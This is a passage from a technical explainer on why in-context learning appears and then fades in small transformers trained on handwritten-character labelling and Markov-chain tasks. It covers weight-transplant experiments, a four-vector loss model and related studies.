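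The contrast between the two networks fits the superposition hypothesis but does not isolate the cause, because the networks differ in the number of characters and labels as well as in strategy. The temperature experiment shows that the heads compensate for one another, but heads that simply make different mistakes would also do that, as the two-head example illustrates. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and the hypothesis somewhat speculative.

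A more direct test would look for the individual associations. Researchers already separate overlapping features in language models with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break up a model's internal activity into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues propose a similar method for attention heads, which would replace the eight heads with 12,800 sparse ones, each of which might correspond to one skip-trigram. If each sparse head responded to a single character and copied a single label, there would be evidence for superposition beyond how the eight heads behave together.

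## Which layer is reused, and why the short-lived strategy forms at all

In the finished network, the second layer finds the stored label and copies it, but it does neither reliably without the vectors that the first layer writes at the label positions. An induction circuit depends on its first layer in a similar way, so Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues checked whether ICL and CIWL use the same parts. They found that the two strategies share nearly the whole second layer and that the switch between them happens in the first. They also argue that this sharing explains why ICL forms at all in a network that ends up with CIWL.

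### How the first layer changes its role

While ICL dominates, some first-layer heads attend from each label to the drawing just before it, as previous-token heads do. As CIWL takes over, their attention shifts to the label itself. The drawing and the label together receive most of the attention from label positions, and the heads behave much the same on the altered test sequences as on ordinary ones.

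The second-layer heads appear to change too. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tracked their induction strength, which is the attention from the query to the label that ICL would choose minus the attention to the other label. On Flip sequences, the induction strength of these heads rises early in training and later turns negative. The heads could have unlearned induction and learned skip-trigram copying in its place, but their weights could also have stayed almost the same while a change in their input shifted their attention.

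The earlier Flip sequence shows how this could work. The context is A 42, B 17, and the query is a drawing of A. In training, A was always paired with 17 and B with 42.

| Period | Where first-layer heads at a label attend | What they add at 42 | What they add at 17 | Label whose key matches the query | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL dominates | The drawing before the label | A description of A | A description of B | 42 | 42 |
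| CIWL dominates | The label itself | A prototype of B | A prototype of A | 17 | 17 |

In both periods, the second layer attends to the label position whose vector resembles a drawing of A and copies that label. The first layer determines which position that is. The entries for the CIWL period assume the prototype reading of the first layer, which Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues could not check directly.

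The second layer's heavy dependence on the first may be a leftover from ICL, and an earlier experiment supports this. Singh and colleagues (2024) found composition through both keys and values in a network trained on data that only ICL could solve. Three of its eight first-layer heads were previous-token heads. With the second layer's attention held at its recorded pattern, accuracy was 99.85% without these three heads and 34% without the other five. With the second layer's value vectors held fixed instead, accuracy was 70% without the three previous-token heads and 99.3% without the other five. So the previous-token heads mainly helped the second layer find the right label, and the other five mainly helped it copy that label.

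### Two weight transplants

Attention patterns suggest that the second layer is shared, but they cannot show whether small changes in its weights matter. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by combining weights from different checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. They split the network in two. The first half contains the embeddings and the first layer, and the second contains the second layer and the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each label. Let $B(s,t)$ be the behaviour of a network whose first half comes from checkpoint $s$ and whose second half comes from checkpoint $t$. The behaviour of the ordinary network at checkpoint $t$ is then $B(t,t)$.

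In one test, they put the final second half into every checkpoint. After the initial flat part of training, the scores on all the evaluators barely changed:

$$B(t,\text{end}) \approx B(t,t).$$

A second half taken from a network that uses CIWL therefore performs ICL when the first half comes from the ICL period, so ICL doesn't need a specialised second layer that training later overwrites. Changes in the first half are enough to produce the switch, because the second half is the same at every point on these curves. The exception at the start reflects the second layer learning its job, which happens in the early phase when the ICL score first rises.

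This test cannot tell us whether changes in the second half would also have been enough. Both halves might have drifted towards CIWL, with either one able to cause the switch. To check, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues froze the first half at a chosen checkpoint $s$ and took the second half from each later checkpoint. Behaviour stayed where it was at $s$:

$$B(s,t) \approx B(s,s) \quad \text{for } t > s.$$

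A combined network whose first half comes from the peak of ICL still relies on ICL, even when its second half comes from after the ordinary network switched away from it. This rules out later changes in the second layer as a cause of the switch.

Weight transplants are risky when the parts come from different runs. Singh and colleagues (2024) fixed a network's first layer to weights from fully trained networks and let the second layer learn. The second layer learned much faster when the transplanted layer came from a network that began with the same random weights. Layers pass information through specific directions in the residual stream, which depend on the starting weights. The two tests above avoid this problem because all their weights come from one run.

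The tests leave two points open. The first half includes the embeddings, so part of the switch could come from changes in the label vectors rather than the attention heads. The first-layer attention patterns show that the heads change, but not how much they contribute to the switch. The tests also use the second layers that training produced. If we froze the first half at the ICL peak and continued training, the second layer might still develop CIWL by itself, since a one-layer network can.

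### Why ICL stalls when it is the only solution

The shared second layer matters for the emergence of ICL as well as its loss. To show this, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained the two-layer network on ICL-only data, which had the same 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each but assigned labels to characters at random in every sequence, so there were no fixed pairings to store. The network made little progress on this data, although it had acquired ICL quickly on bursty data. ICL therefore emerges more easily here when it is not the only way to solve the task.

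The loss during the stall was about $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, far below the roughly 9.46 of a network that spread its guess evenly over 12,800 labels. The stalled network gives equal probability to the two labels in the context, so some part of it already copies labels from the input, but the network cannot yet choose between them.

Singh and colleagues (2024) had studied this kind of plateau in the smaller task with 50 characters and five labels. Throughout training, they clamped some parts of the induction circuit to their perfect form, so the network only had to learn the rest. They identified three parts that have to develop together: the first-layer heads that move each drawing onto its label, the match between queries and keys in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output. The whole circuit took about 200,000 training steps to emerge from the plateau. When they supplied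 the first-layer part, the transition took about 75,000. When they supplied the whole matching operation and left only copying to learn, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau.

In their explanation, the three parts multiply each other's effect. A previous-token head doesn't reduce the loss until a second-layer head uses its output for matching, and a matching head has nothing to match until the previous-token head works. Each part therefore gets only a weak training signal while the others are undeveloped. They also found that more classes delayed the matching part and more labels delayed the copying part. Both findings suggest the plateau should be much longer with thousands of classes than with 50.

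If that is right, supplying the second layer should end the stall, and it did. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues took the second half of the network that had finished training on bursty data, held it fixed, and trained the first half on ICL-only data, and the network learned ICL rapidly. Together with the transplants, this shows that the second layer of a CIWL network can carry out ICL and that having it available makes ICL much easier to learn.

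CIWL might help ICL on bursty data by training the second layer early. A second-layer head can start to learn CIWL without any previous-token head, because the query can match the label's own vector. The fixed pairings therefore give the second layer a training signal from the start, and its matching and copying improve. A first-layer head that moves a drawing onto the neighbouring label then becomes useful almost at once, because the second layer already attends to vectors that resemble the query drawing. This account fits the experiments, but nobody has followed the training signal through the two layers to confirm it.

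The transplanted half also includes the unembedding, so some of the speed-up could come from label outputs that are already in place. That probably isn't the main effect, because the stalled network already produced the two context labels and lacked only the ability to choose between them.

### Second layers from a network without ICL

The finished network had used ICL earlier in its training, so its second layer might help ICL only because ICL had shaped it. To rule this out, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a network on CIWL-only data. These sequences come from the same distribution as the CIWL evaluator, so an induction circuit can't solve them. They took the second half from different checkpoints of this run, held it fixed, and trained the first half on ICL-only data as before.

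ICL emerged only with second halves taken from checkpoints between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences (about 306,000 to 984,000 training steps). Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found these limits by binary search, repeatedly testing a checkpoint between one that worked and one that failed.

We would expect the lower limit, since a second layer that has not yet learned to match and copy cannot help. They suggest that the upper limit arises because the second layer eventually specialises too much on CIWL. CIWL-only data does not reward matching two drawings, so the second layer can use whatever features best connect a character with its label, even if those features no longer resemble a drawing.

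The second layer from the bursty run, by contrast, still supported ICL at the end of training, after the network had switched to CIWL. This layer had been part of an induction circuit, which may have left it in a form that works with drawings. Bursty data also always include a matching drawing, so there may be some pressure to keep that form even late in training. The difference suggests that the route to CIWL affects the final circuit, even though CIWL can develop without ICL.

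The timing fits the proposed explanation less well. On bursty data, ICL is already present after about 3 million sequences, but second layers from the CIWL-only run become useful for ICL only after about 9.8 million. CIWL alone therefore doesn't build a usable second layer early enough to explain ICL's first appearance. One plausible reason for the gap is that the experiment holds the second layer fixed, so it must already be good enough, while in ordinary training a half-formed second layer can improve as ICL develops. Another is that on bursty data both strategies train the second layer at once, which could speed up its development. In either case, the two strategies probably help each other early in training. The window in which the CIWL-only second layers are useful shows that a second layer can become suitable for ICL without any training on ICL, but not that CIWL builds the second layer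 and ICL then uses it.

### The three conditions

In the remaining experiment, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues took checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on ordinary bursty data, where ICL is possible. ICL emerged and then faded as usual when training resumed from early checkpoints, but it never emerged when training resumed from later ones, where CIWL had fully formed.

From these results they derive three conditions for the temporary appearance of ICL.

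To form, ICL must reduce the loss on the training data, and bursty data guarantee that it does. A comparison between the 2022 and 2023 studies supports this. Singh, Chan and colleagues noted that ICL reached a higher peak and declined more gradually when more of the training sequences were bursty.

ICL must also be *on the way*, meaning that its circuit is close to the path the network takes towards CIWL. The evidence is the shared second layer, the stall on ICL-only data and the window for transplants. Once a suitable second layer exists, the network can gain ICL by changing only the first layer, and lose it by changing that layer again.

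Finally, ICL must form quickly relative to CIWL. CIWL has to store 12,800 pairings, which leaves time for ICL to form. In the run with 1,600 classes of five drawings, CIWL had far less to store, and ICL never appeared. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar effect on Markov-chain data, where the relative learning speed of two circuits determines whether the network first moves to a memorizing solution or to one that uses an induction head.

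The experiment with later CIWL-only checkpoints supports the third condition, but there are two ways to explain the result. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues describe it as competition, in which a first layer already committed to CIWL can't easily turn into previous-token heads. Alternatively, ICL may fail to emerge because it is no longer useful. A network that has fully learned CIWL makes very few errors on bursty data, which leaves hardly any training signal to build ICL, even if the two strategies don't compete for any part of the network. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Doing so would require data on which CIWL is fully formed but still leaves a substantial error that only ICL can remove.

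Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues use the game theory term *coopetition* for two strategies that compete for some parts of a network and share others. In this network, ICL and CIWL compete for the first layer, because attention at a label can't be both mostly on the previous drawing and mostly on the label itself, and they cooperate through the second. A mathematical model with four learned vectors, two of them shared, reproduces the rise and fall of ICL.

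In their talk slides, they also describe a "backwards hysteresis", in which a later strategy affects how an earlier one develops. Hysteresis usually means that a system's present state depends on its past. The label fits only if "later" means later to dominate the output. CIWL's circuit is already developing when ICL appears, so the experiments can be explained without any influence backwards in time.

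### Two explanations that the experiments reject

Before settling on this account, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the appearance of ICL.

ICL is not a necessary step towards CIWL, since CIWL developed without ICL in the run with previous-token attention blocked. Why ICL forms at all therefore needs another explanation.

In the same run, blocking ICL made little difference to when CIWL developed. If ICL had been holding CIWL back by occupying the first layer, CIWL should have developed noticeably sooner. So although CIWL eventually displaces ICL, ICL seems to do little to delay CIWL.

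ICL might instead appear early because the starting weights happen to contain most of an induction circuit. This idea draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialised network already contains small subnetworks well suited to the task.

To test this, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for the first-layer heads responsible for ICL in their main run, and attention patterns suggested heads 1, 4 and 7. Removing them from checkpoints around the ICL peak, between about 3 million and 15 million sequences, reduced accuracy on the ICL evaluator to chance, which confirmed that ICL depended on them. They then retrained the network from the same starting weights with the three heads disabled throughout. ICL still emerged, only slightly later, and faded somewhat more slowly than in the main run.

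This shows that ICL does not depend on those particular heads having favourable starting weights. Starting weights could still matter, because five other heads remained and any of them could have started with usable weights. But if many different heads can take over, a lucky subnetwork explains little. Singh and colleagues (2024) found something similar in the second layer, where the head that learned the ICL task fastest by itself also became the strongest head in the full network. Starting weights seem to influence which heads carry ICL and how soon, but not whether it appears.

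*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* studies a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, which can build an induction circuit from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Training settles on one of these circuits or a combination, and the outcome is hard to predict from the starting weights. Two of the circuits that share a component also helped each other form, which independently supports the idea that shared parts produce cooperation. However, all three circuits carry out the same strategy, so the result doesn't show that an in-context and an in-weights strategy can cooperate.

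### Similar effects in other networks

Cooperation through a shared part also appears when a network learns several tasks at once. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to work out an unknown function from examples in the input, with each sequence drawn from one family of functions, such as linear or quadratic ones. A network trained only on linear functions took about 35,600 steps to leave its plateau. A network trained on six families together, with the same total data per step, left the plateau for linear functions after about 1,900 steps. In another family, the output is the product of two unknown entries of a list of +1s and −1s. A network trained on that family alone was still on the plateau after a million steps, but one trained on the mixture left it after about 2,300.

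Kim and colleagues explain this by a structure that the tasks share and that is hard to learn from any one of them. In support, they saved networks that had just left the plateau on one task and trained them on another, where the plateau was then shorter. This resembles transplanting a CIWL second layer into a network that has to learn ICL, but the structure their tasks share is something other than an induction head. Pretraining on a task that an induction head solves did not shorten the plateaus on the other tasks much, and they don't know what the shared structure is. The help also sometimes went only one way, as when a task based on random automata shortened the plateaus of the others without any benefit to its own. We would also expect one-way help if CIWL speeds up ICL but doesn't need ICL.

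In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the competition between ICL and IWL on the handwritten-character task, using transformers with 4 and 12 layers. In networks with good IWL, the final vectors for the query drawings clustered by character but hardly changed when the context gave the character a different label. Networks with good ICL showed the opposite pattern. They conclude that the two strategies conflict because the transformer encodes the context and the query in the same space. When they changed the architecture to process the context and the query separately, the network did well on tests of both ICL and IWL.

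That supports competition for a limited resource, but in the representation of the query, whereas Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues place it in first-layer attention at the labels. Both accounts could be right for different networks. Chen and colleagues also found that a larger image encoder, with 512 numbers per drawing instead of 64, nearly eliminated ICL and greatly improved IWL, even though they reduced the encoding to 64 numbers before it entered the transformer. Their explanation is that the network tends to ignore the context when the query drawing alone is informative enough. This fits the third condition if better encodings make the stored pairings quicker to learn, though Chen and colleagues did not measure learning speed.

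### How far the argument reaches

The evidence for a shared second layer is strong in the network that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied, because the transplants are direct interventions and the two tests support each other. The tests show that the second layer works the same way before and after the switch, but not what it reads from the first layer.

The prototype reading would fill that gap, and the stability of the second layer is indirect evidence for it. If the same keys and queries match a drawing of A in both periods, then what the first layer writes at label 17 late in training must produce much the same match in the second layer as a description of A. A more direct check could hold the second layer's weights fixed, since they barely matter to the switch, and compare the key at a label next to a drawing of A, computed with the first layer from early in training, with the key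 at label 17, computed with the first layer from late in training. Similar keys would support the prototype reading, although each head might match on only part of the information.

ICL may need help from CIWL only when the matching problem is large enough to create a long plateau. The abstract of the 2025 paper states more broadly that ICL can only emerge through the simultaneous, slow development of CIWL, but this describes a two-layer attention-only network with 12,800 classes, where ICL-only training stalled. With 50 classes, a network of the same depth learned ICL from ICL-only data, and Muşat and colleagues saw an induction circuit form on data with nothing to memorise.

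The architecture also limits how far these results apply. The two-layer network acquires ICL only with learned position embeddings, and the experiments on reuse leave out feed-forward blocks. In a deeper network, ICL and CIWL could use separate layers. Evidence on how depth affects the balance between ICL and IWL is inconsistent. Chen and colleagues found stronger ICL and weaker IWL in 12-layer transformers than in four-layer ones, but Kapl and colleagues found that their ordinary 12-layer network ended with less ICL and more IWL than their four-layer one. The two studies used different data and training lengths, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Neither study used a CIWL evaluator or tested whether the strategies share layers.

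The labelling task may also favour this kind of sharing. ICL and CIWL both end by copying one of two labels from the context, so the same second layer can serve both. An in-weights strategy that produces an answer absent from the input would need a different last step. Transformers trained on mixtures of Markov chains show the opposite pattern of reuse, so it is not a general rule that later layers persist and earlier ones change when transformers switch strategies.

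## A four-vector model of shared and competing parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reduced their account of the labelling network to a single equation with four learned vectors and no tokens, images or attention. Two of the vectors stand for the two jobs the first layer can do. The other two stand for the second layer, which ICL and CIWL share, as the weight transplants showed. When gradient descent adjusts the vectors to lower the loss, ICL rises and then falls, as it does in the real network. The equation also suggested a change to the training data that would make ICL last.

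### The earlier model of a single circuit

The equation extends a simpler one from Singh and colleagues (2024), who wanted to explain why an induction circuit appears suddenly after a long plateau. The simpler model has three learned vectors, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the loss is low only if all three are right:

$$\mathcal{L}(a,b,c)=\frac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2 .$$

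The starred vectors are the targets. The learned vectors appear in the loss only as a product because the parts of an induction circuit multiply each other's effect.

We can see the size of this effect by replacing each vector with a single number and setting every target to 1, which makes the loss $\frac12(1-abc)^2$. Suppose $a$ is 0.1. If $b$ and $c$ are 1, the slope of the loss in $a$ is −0.9, so $a$ grows quickly. If $c$ is 0.1 and $b$ is still 1, the slope is only about −0.1, and if all three are 0.1, it is about −0.01. Each additional undeveloped part therefore makes the slope roughly ten times smaller.

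When all three vectors are zero, every slope is zero, even though the loss is far from its minimum. Singh and colleagues prove that this is a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving a small distance $\varepsilon$ in a good direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^3$, compared with $\varepsilon^2$ in a model with two vectors. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these factors are 0.001 and 0.01. A circuit with more parts should therefore take longer to leave its plateau.

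Singh and colleagues also clamped the vectors, as they had clamped parts of the real induction circuit. When they held $c$ at its target throughout training, the loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, but the drop came sooner. When they held both $b$ and $c$ at their targets, the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve.

They then tried a test that took less compute. They trained all three vectors normally and replaced $b$ and $c$ with their targets only when measuring the loss at each point in training. In this test, $a$ still seemed to develop suddenly. It does so in an ordinary run because its training signal is weak until $b$ and $c$ have grown. An abrupt change in one part of a circuit therefore does not mean that the part is hard to learn by itself.

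This model can explain the plateau, but it contains only one strategy, so nothing in it could make a circuit fade after it forms.

### Two circuits that share parts

The 2025 model adds a fourth vector, $d$, which forms a second circuit with the same $b$ and $c$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu_1\right)\times \lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

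Here $a\otimes b\otimes c$ is the array with entries $a_i b_j c_k$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of an array's squared entries. The expression with $a^*$ is the ICL circuit's error, and the one with $d^*$ is the CIWL circuit's error.

| Symbol | What it stands for | Value in the main simulation |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | The first layer's role in ICL, attending from a label to the drawing before it | 20 numbers |
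| $d$ | The first layer's role in CIWL, attending from a label to itself | 160 numbers |
| $b$, $c$ | The shared second layer | 20 numbers each |
| $\mu_1$ | The lasting advantage of CIWL over ICL | 0.1 |
| $\alpha$ | The strength of competition for the first layer | 0.1 |

The model multiplies the two errors because the network needs only one strategy to label its training sequences. If either error is zero and $\mu_1$ is also zero, the product is zero. Adding the errors would force the network to learn both strategies.

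When $\mu_1$ is positive, the strategies are no longer equally good. A perfect CIWL circuit makes the product zero regardless of the ICL circuit, but a perfect ICL circuit leaves the bracket at $\mu_1$, so some loss remains until the CIWL error is also zero.

The competition term represents the conflict between the first layer's two roles, and it grows when $a$ and $d$ are both large. With $\mu_1$ and $\alpha$ both positive, the loss is zero when $a$ is zero and the other three vectors match their targets. This solution corresponds to a network that uses only CIWL.

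The two strategies cooperate through $b$ and $c$, which appear in both errors. Progress on either strategy moves $b$ and $c$ towards the same targets and strengthens the training signal for the other strategy's first-layer vector.

The speeds differ because larger vectors take longer to learn. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues rescale each term of the loss by the size of its arrays. If that rescaling amounts to averaging over the entries, each entry of $d$ affects the error in $d$ an eighth as much as each entry of $a$ affects the error in $a$. The size of $d$ represents the slowness of CIWL.

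### A worked example with single numbers

The next calculation is a simplification for illustration and does not come from the 2025 paper. Replace each vector with one number, set all four targets to 1, and let $\mu_1=\alpha=0.1$. Hold $b$ and $c$ at 1, as if the second layer had finished developing. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(a,d)=\left((1-a)^2+0.1\right)(1-d)^2+0.1\,a^2d^2 .$$

Suppose the network has just learned ICL and has no CIWL, so $a=1$ and $d=0$. For any value of $a$, we can find the $d$ that minimizes the loss. These values show where gradient descent is heading, though it does not follow them exactly.

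| Situation | $a$ | $d$ | Loss | Slope in $a$ | Slope in $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Best $d$ while ICL is complete | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Best $d$ when ICL is half gone | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.023 | +0.08 | 0 |
| CIWL only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ICL only, $d$ grows and $a$ stays constant. Once $d$ is above zero, the competition term makes the slope in $a$ positive, so gradient descent starts to shrink $a$. A smaller $a$ favors a larger $d$, which pushes $a$ down further, until only CIWL is left.

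ICL declines because the pull that maintains it weakens as CIWL improves. The pull on $a$ towards its target is $2(1-a)(1-d)^2$, where $(1-d)^2$ is the CIWL error. When this error is small, ICL can do little to reduce the loss further. At $a=0.5$ and $d=0.93$, the pull is about 0.004, while the push from the competition term is about 0.087, roughly 20 times as strong.

ICL fades only if both $\mu_1$ and $\alpha$ are nonzero. If we set $\mu_1$ to zero and keep the competition, the loss and its slope are already zero at $a=1$, $d=0$. Any growth in $d$ would raise the loss, so ICL stays. If we set $\alpha$ to zero and keep $\mu_1$, then $d$ grows to 1 but nothing pushes $a$ down, and the network ends up with both circuits.

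The same equation gives two possible reasons why ICL never emerged in a network that had already learned CIWL. With $d=1$, the CIWL error is zero, so $a$ gets no signal to grow. The competition term also pushes any small $a$ back to zero. Either effect alone would keep ICL from forming, so we can't tell from the model which one matters in the real network.

A small advantage for CIWL may not be enough to displace ICL. With $\mu_1=0.05$ and everything else unchanged, gradient descent from $a=1$, $d=0$ stops near $a=0.97$, $d=0.35$, where the loss is about 0.033. The loss is still zero at $a=0$, $d=1$, but any path there from the stopping point passes through higher loss. This barrier depends on holding $b$ and $c$ fixed. Letting them grow would lower the loss further, so the full model might not stop there.

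### What the simulations show

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues simulated the full model with random starting vectors and a learning rate of 1. The ICL error fell quickly after an initial plateau, stayed low for a while, and then rose as $a$ returned to zero and $d$ approached its target. The order of events matches that in the real network, but the timescales can't be compared because a simulation step doesn't correspond to a fixed number of training sequences.

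Across 12 random seeds, the timing and size of the changes in the simulation varied, but most runs had the same overall shape. In some runs, the vectors were still on the plateau when the simulation ended, probably because of the saddle point. None of the six runs of the real network on bursty data got stuck like this. One likely reason is that the real network has eight heads in each layer, which gives it several chances to develop each part, while the four-vector model has only one copy of each.

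With $\mu_1=0$ and the same 12 seeds, ICL formed first and remained, and the competition term drove $d$ to zero. The single-number version gave the same result, but here $b$ and $c$ were free to change.

The simulations also showed an effect that nobody had built in. After about 5,000 steps, when ICL was almost fully learned, the CIWL error briefly rose a little before falling again. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues then found a similar bump in the real network's loss on the CIWL evaluator. They see this as support for the model, although they don't fully understand the bump. They guess that competition from the newly formed ICL circuit temporarily sets CIWL back.

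The shared parts could also cause the bump without any competition. Suppose $d$ so far has a component of 0.3 along its target, which has length 1, and a component of 0.6 in a wrong direction. Let $p$ be the combined strength of $b$ and $c$, where 1 is their final value. The CIWL error is then $(1-0.3p)^2+(0.6p)^2$. When $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the error increases from 0.81 to 0.85, because a stronger second layer amplifies the wrong component along with the right one. ICL forming first would raise $p$ by strengthening $b$ and $c$. Running the simulation with $\alpha=0$ would help separate the explanations, since the bump should disappear if competition causes it.

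Something similar could happen in the real network. On a CIWL sequence, no drawing in the context matches the query, but a newly formed induction circuit might still favor the label next to the drawing that looks slightly more similar. A network that gives each label a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. If it gives one label 90% and is right only half the time, its average loss is 1.20. The loss on the CIWL evaluator could therefore rise because ICL has become more confident, even if the CIWL circuit has not got worse. The match between the two bumps is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for competition in particular.

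The simulations leave the model's account of cooperation mostly untested. One test would be to remove the CIWL circuit, which leaves the single-circuit model of 2024, and check whether the plateau gets longer, since the real network stalls on ICL-only data. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues do not report this comparison. The model also gives both strategies identical targets for $b$ and $c$, so it cannot reproduce the finding that second layers trained for a long time on CIWL-only data become unusable for ICL.

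### Testing the model with identical drawings

The simulations with $\mu_1=0$ suggest that ICL lasts only if it forms faster than CIWL and is just as good in the long run. ICL already forms faster on bursty data with many classes, so Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for a change to the data that would remove its long-run disadvantage.

They reasoned that ICL's disadvantage might come from the difference between two drawings of the same character. CIWL matches the query drawing to the same label every time, while ICL matches it to any of 20 drawings, so ICL's match may be less reliable. To remove this variation, they made the context drawing from the query's class identical to the query drawing. Each class still had 20 drawings and one label across the training set, so CIWL had as much to learn as before.

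In the two-layer network, ICL then emerged and persisted. Accuracy on the Flip evaluator rose towards 100% and stayed there, instead of falling to 0% as it had with ordinary bursty data.

They repeated the test in the 12-layer setting from 2023, making all three context drawings from the query's class identical to the query. ICL showed no sign of declining, whereas it was clearly declining in the run with ordinary data. This comparison is less decisive than the one in the small network because ICL had not faded completely in the large network even with ordinary data.

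This is the best evidence for the model because it confirmed a prediction about new training data in a much larger network, but it has several limitations.

Identical drawings probably also make ICL faster to learn, since the second layer only has to recognise an exact copy. In the model, speed and lasting advantage are separate settings, and the experiment may have changed both. Speed alone should only delay the loss of ICL, so ICL's persistence suggests that the advantage of CIWL shrank, though not necessarily to zero. In the single-number version, $d$ starts to grow at a rate of $2\mu_1$, so a tiny advantage could take longer to displace ICL than the run lasted, or might never displace it.

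The result also weakens the 2023 conjecture that IWL eventually replaces ICL because softmax attention is never perfectly precise. Softmax has the same limitation when the drawings are identical, yet ICL persisted in that case, and CIWL also relies on softmax attention. The imprecision may still contribute, since two different drawings match less clearly than two identical ones, but it does not by itself explain CIWL's advantage.

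Finally, the network with identical drawings never had to match two different drawings of the same character. Its ICL persisted, which shows that an exact-matching strategy can last, but exact matching is a narrower skill than the approximate matching that faded in the original experiments.

### Where the lasting advantage comes from

The model's main limit is that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues set $\mu_1$ by hand. The equation shows what follows if CIWL has a lasting advantage and competes with ICL for the first layer, but not why CIWL has that advantage. The experiment with identical drawings suggests that variation among drawings is one source of the advantage in the labelling task. One could measure it more directly, for example by comparing the lowest training loss of a network that can only use CIWL, because its first layer can't attend to previous tokens, with the lowest loss of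 a network that can only use ICL.

The model also takes as an input which strategy is faster. In the sine-curve task of Ku and colleagues, IWL came before ICL. The four-vector model could reproduce this order if we swapped the sizes of $a$ and $d$ and added $\mu_1$ to the other error. But it can't predict the order for a new task without separate information about how quickly each strategy forms and how well it eventually performs.

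*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) derives a lasting preference for memorization, instead of assuming one, in networks trained on a finite number of tasks. The solution that memorizes those tasks minimizes the training loss, so training always moves towards it. Along the way, the network has learned only a simplified approximation of the memorizing solution, which is close to the solution that generalizes to new tasks. The network therefore seems to generalize first and memorize later.

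The 2026 account differs from the four-vector model in more than the origin of the preference. In the four-vector model, ICL and CIWL are separate circuits, and one displaces the other. In the 2026 account, the generalizing strategy is an unfinished form of the memorizing one, so it can fade without a competing circuit. The transplant experiments support separate roles for the first layer in the labelling network, but they don't show whether the same is true for other tasks.

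*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives a reason to doubt it. A one-layer transformer trained on a task called Balls and Urns makes the same change from a generalizing to a memorizing strategy, though it never forms induction heads. The two strategies have no second layer to share, so the lasting preference for memorizing in that task can't depend on the parts that $b$ and $c$ stand for.

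## Four algorithms for predicting mixtures of Markov chains

Balls and Urns simplifies an earlier task from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). In Balls and Urns, each sequence consists of independent draws from one urn, so the order of the draws carries no information. In the earlier task, order matters because each state depends on the one before it. A transformer trained on these sequences can predict the next state by counting what has happened so far in the sequence, or by identifying which training process produced the sequence and recalling that process's probabilities from its weights. Each approach has a cruder and a finer version, which makes four algorithms. In this task, ICL rises and falls as one of the four replaces another.

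### The task

In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A chain with $C$ states has a $C \times C$ transition matrix $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. Its stationary distribution $\pi$ gives the fixed share of time $\pi_i$ that the chain spends in each state $i$ over a long run.

Before training, Park and colleagues drew $K$ random transition matrices over 10 states and kept them fixed. $K$, which measures the diversity of the training data, ranged from 4 to 2,048. They drew each row with every possible set of 10 probabilities equally likely, so knowing one chain doesn't help to predict another. To make a training sequence, they picked one of the $K$ chains at random and ran it for 512 states. The network had to predict every state from the ones before it, without being told which chain had produced them.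 They generated new sequences at every training step, so the network could not memorize whole sequences, but it could store the $K$ fixed matrices.

The standard network has two layers, each with attention and a feed-forward block, and trains on 128 sequences per step for about 108,000 steps. It uses rotary position embeddings, which kept the two-layer labelling network from acquiring ICL but don't prevent it here.

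Park and colleagues tested the network on seen chains, which are among the $K$ training chains, and on unseen chains, whose matrices they drew afresh in the same way. They gave the network sequences of 400 states ending in each of the ten states and collected its predictions into an estimated matrix $\hat T$. They then compared $\hat T$ with the true matrix $T^*$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

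$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat T \,\Vert\, T^*) = \sum_i \pi^*_i \sum_j \hat T_{ij} \log \frac{\hat T_{ij}}{T^*_{ij}} .$$

It is zero when the two matrices agree. The test on unseen chains serves the same purpose as the ICL evaluator in the labelling task, because the model can't get the right answer from stored matrices.

### Retrieval and inference

A retrieval algorithm uses the input to identify a chain seen in training and reads its probabilities from the weights. Park and colleagues call it fuzzy because it doesn't pick a single chain. It averages over all $K$ of them, giving more weight to those that fit the context better. If $p_k$ is the share of training sequences that come from chain $k$, and $L_k$ is the likelihood of the context under that chain, the predicted probability that state $j$ comes after the current state $x_t$ is

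$$P(x_{t+1}=j) = \frac{\sum_k p_k L_k\, T^{(k)}_{x_t j}}{\sum_k p_k L_k} .$$

The two retrieval algorithms differ only in how they compute $L_k$. Unigram retrieval uses how often each state occurs, and bigram retrieval uses pairs of successive states:

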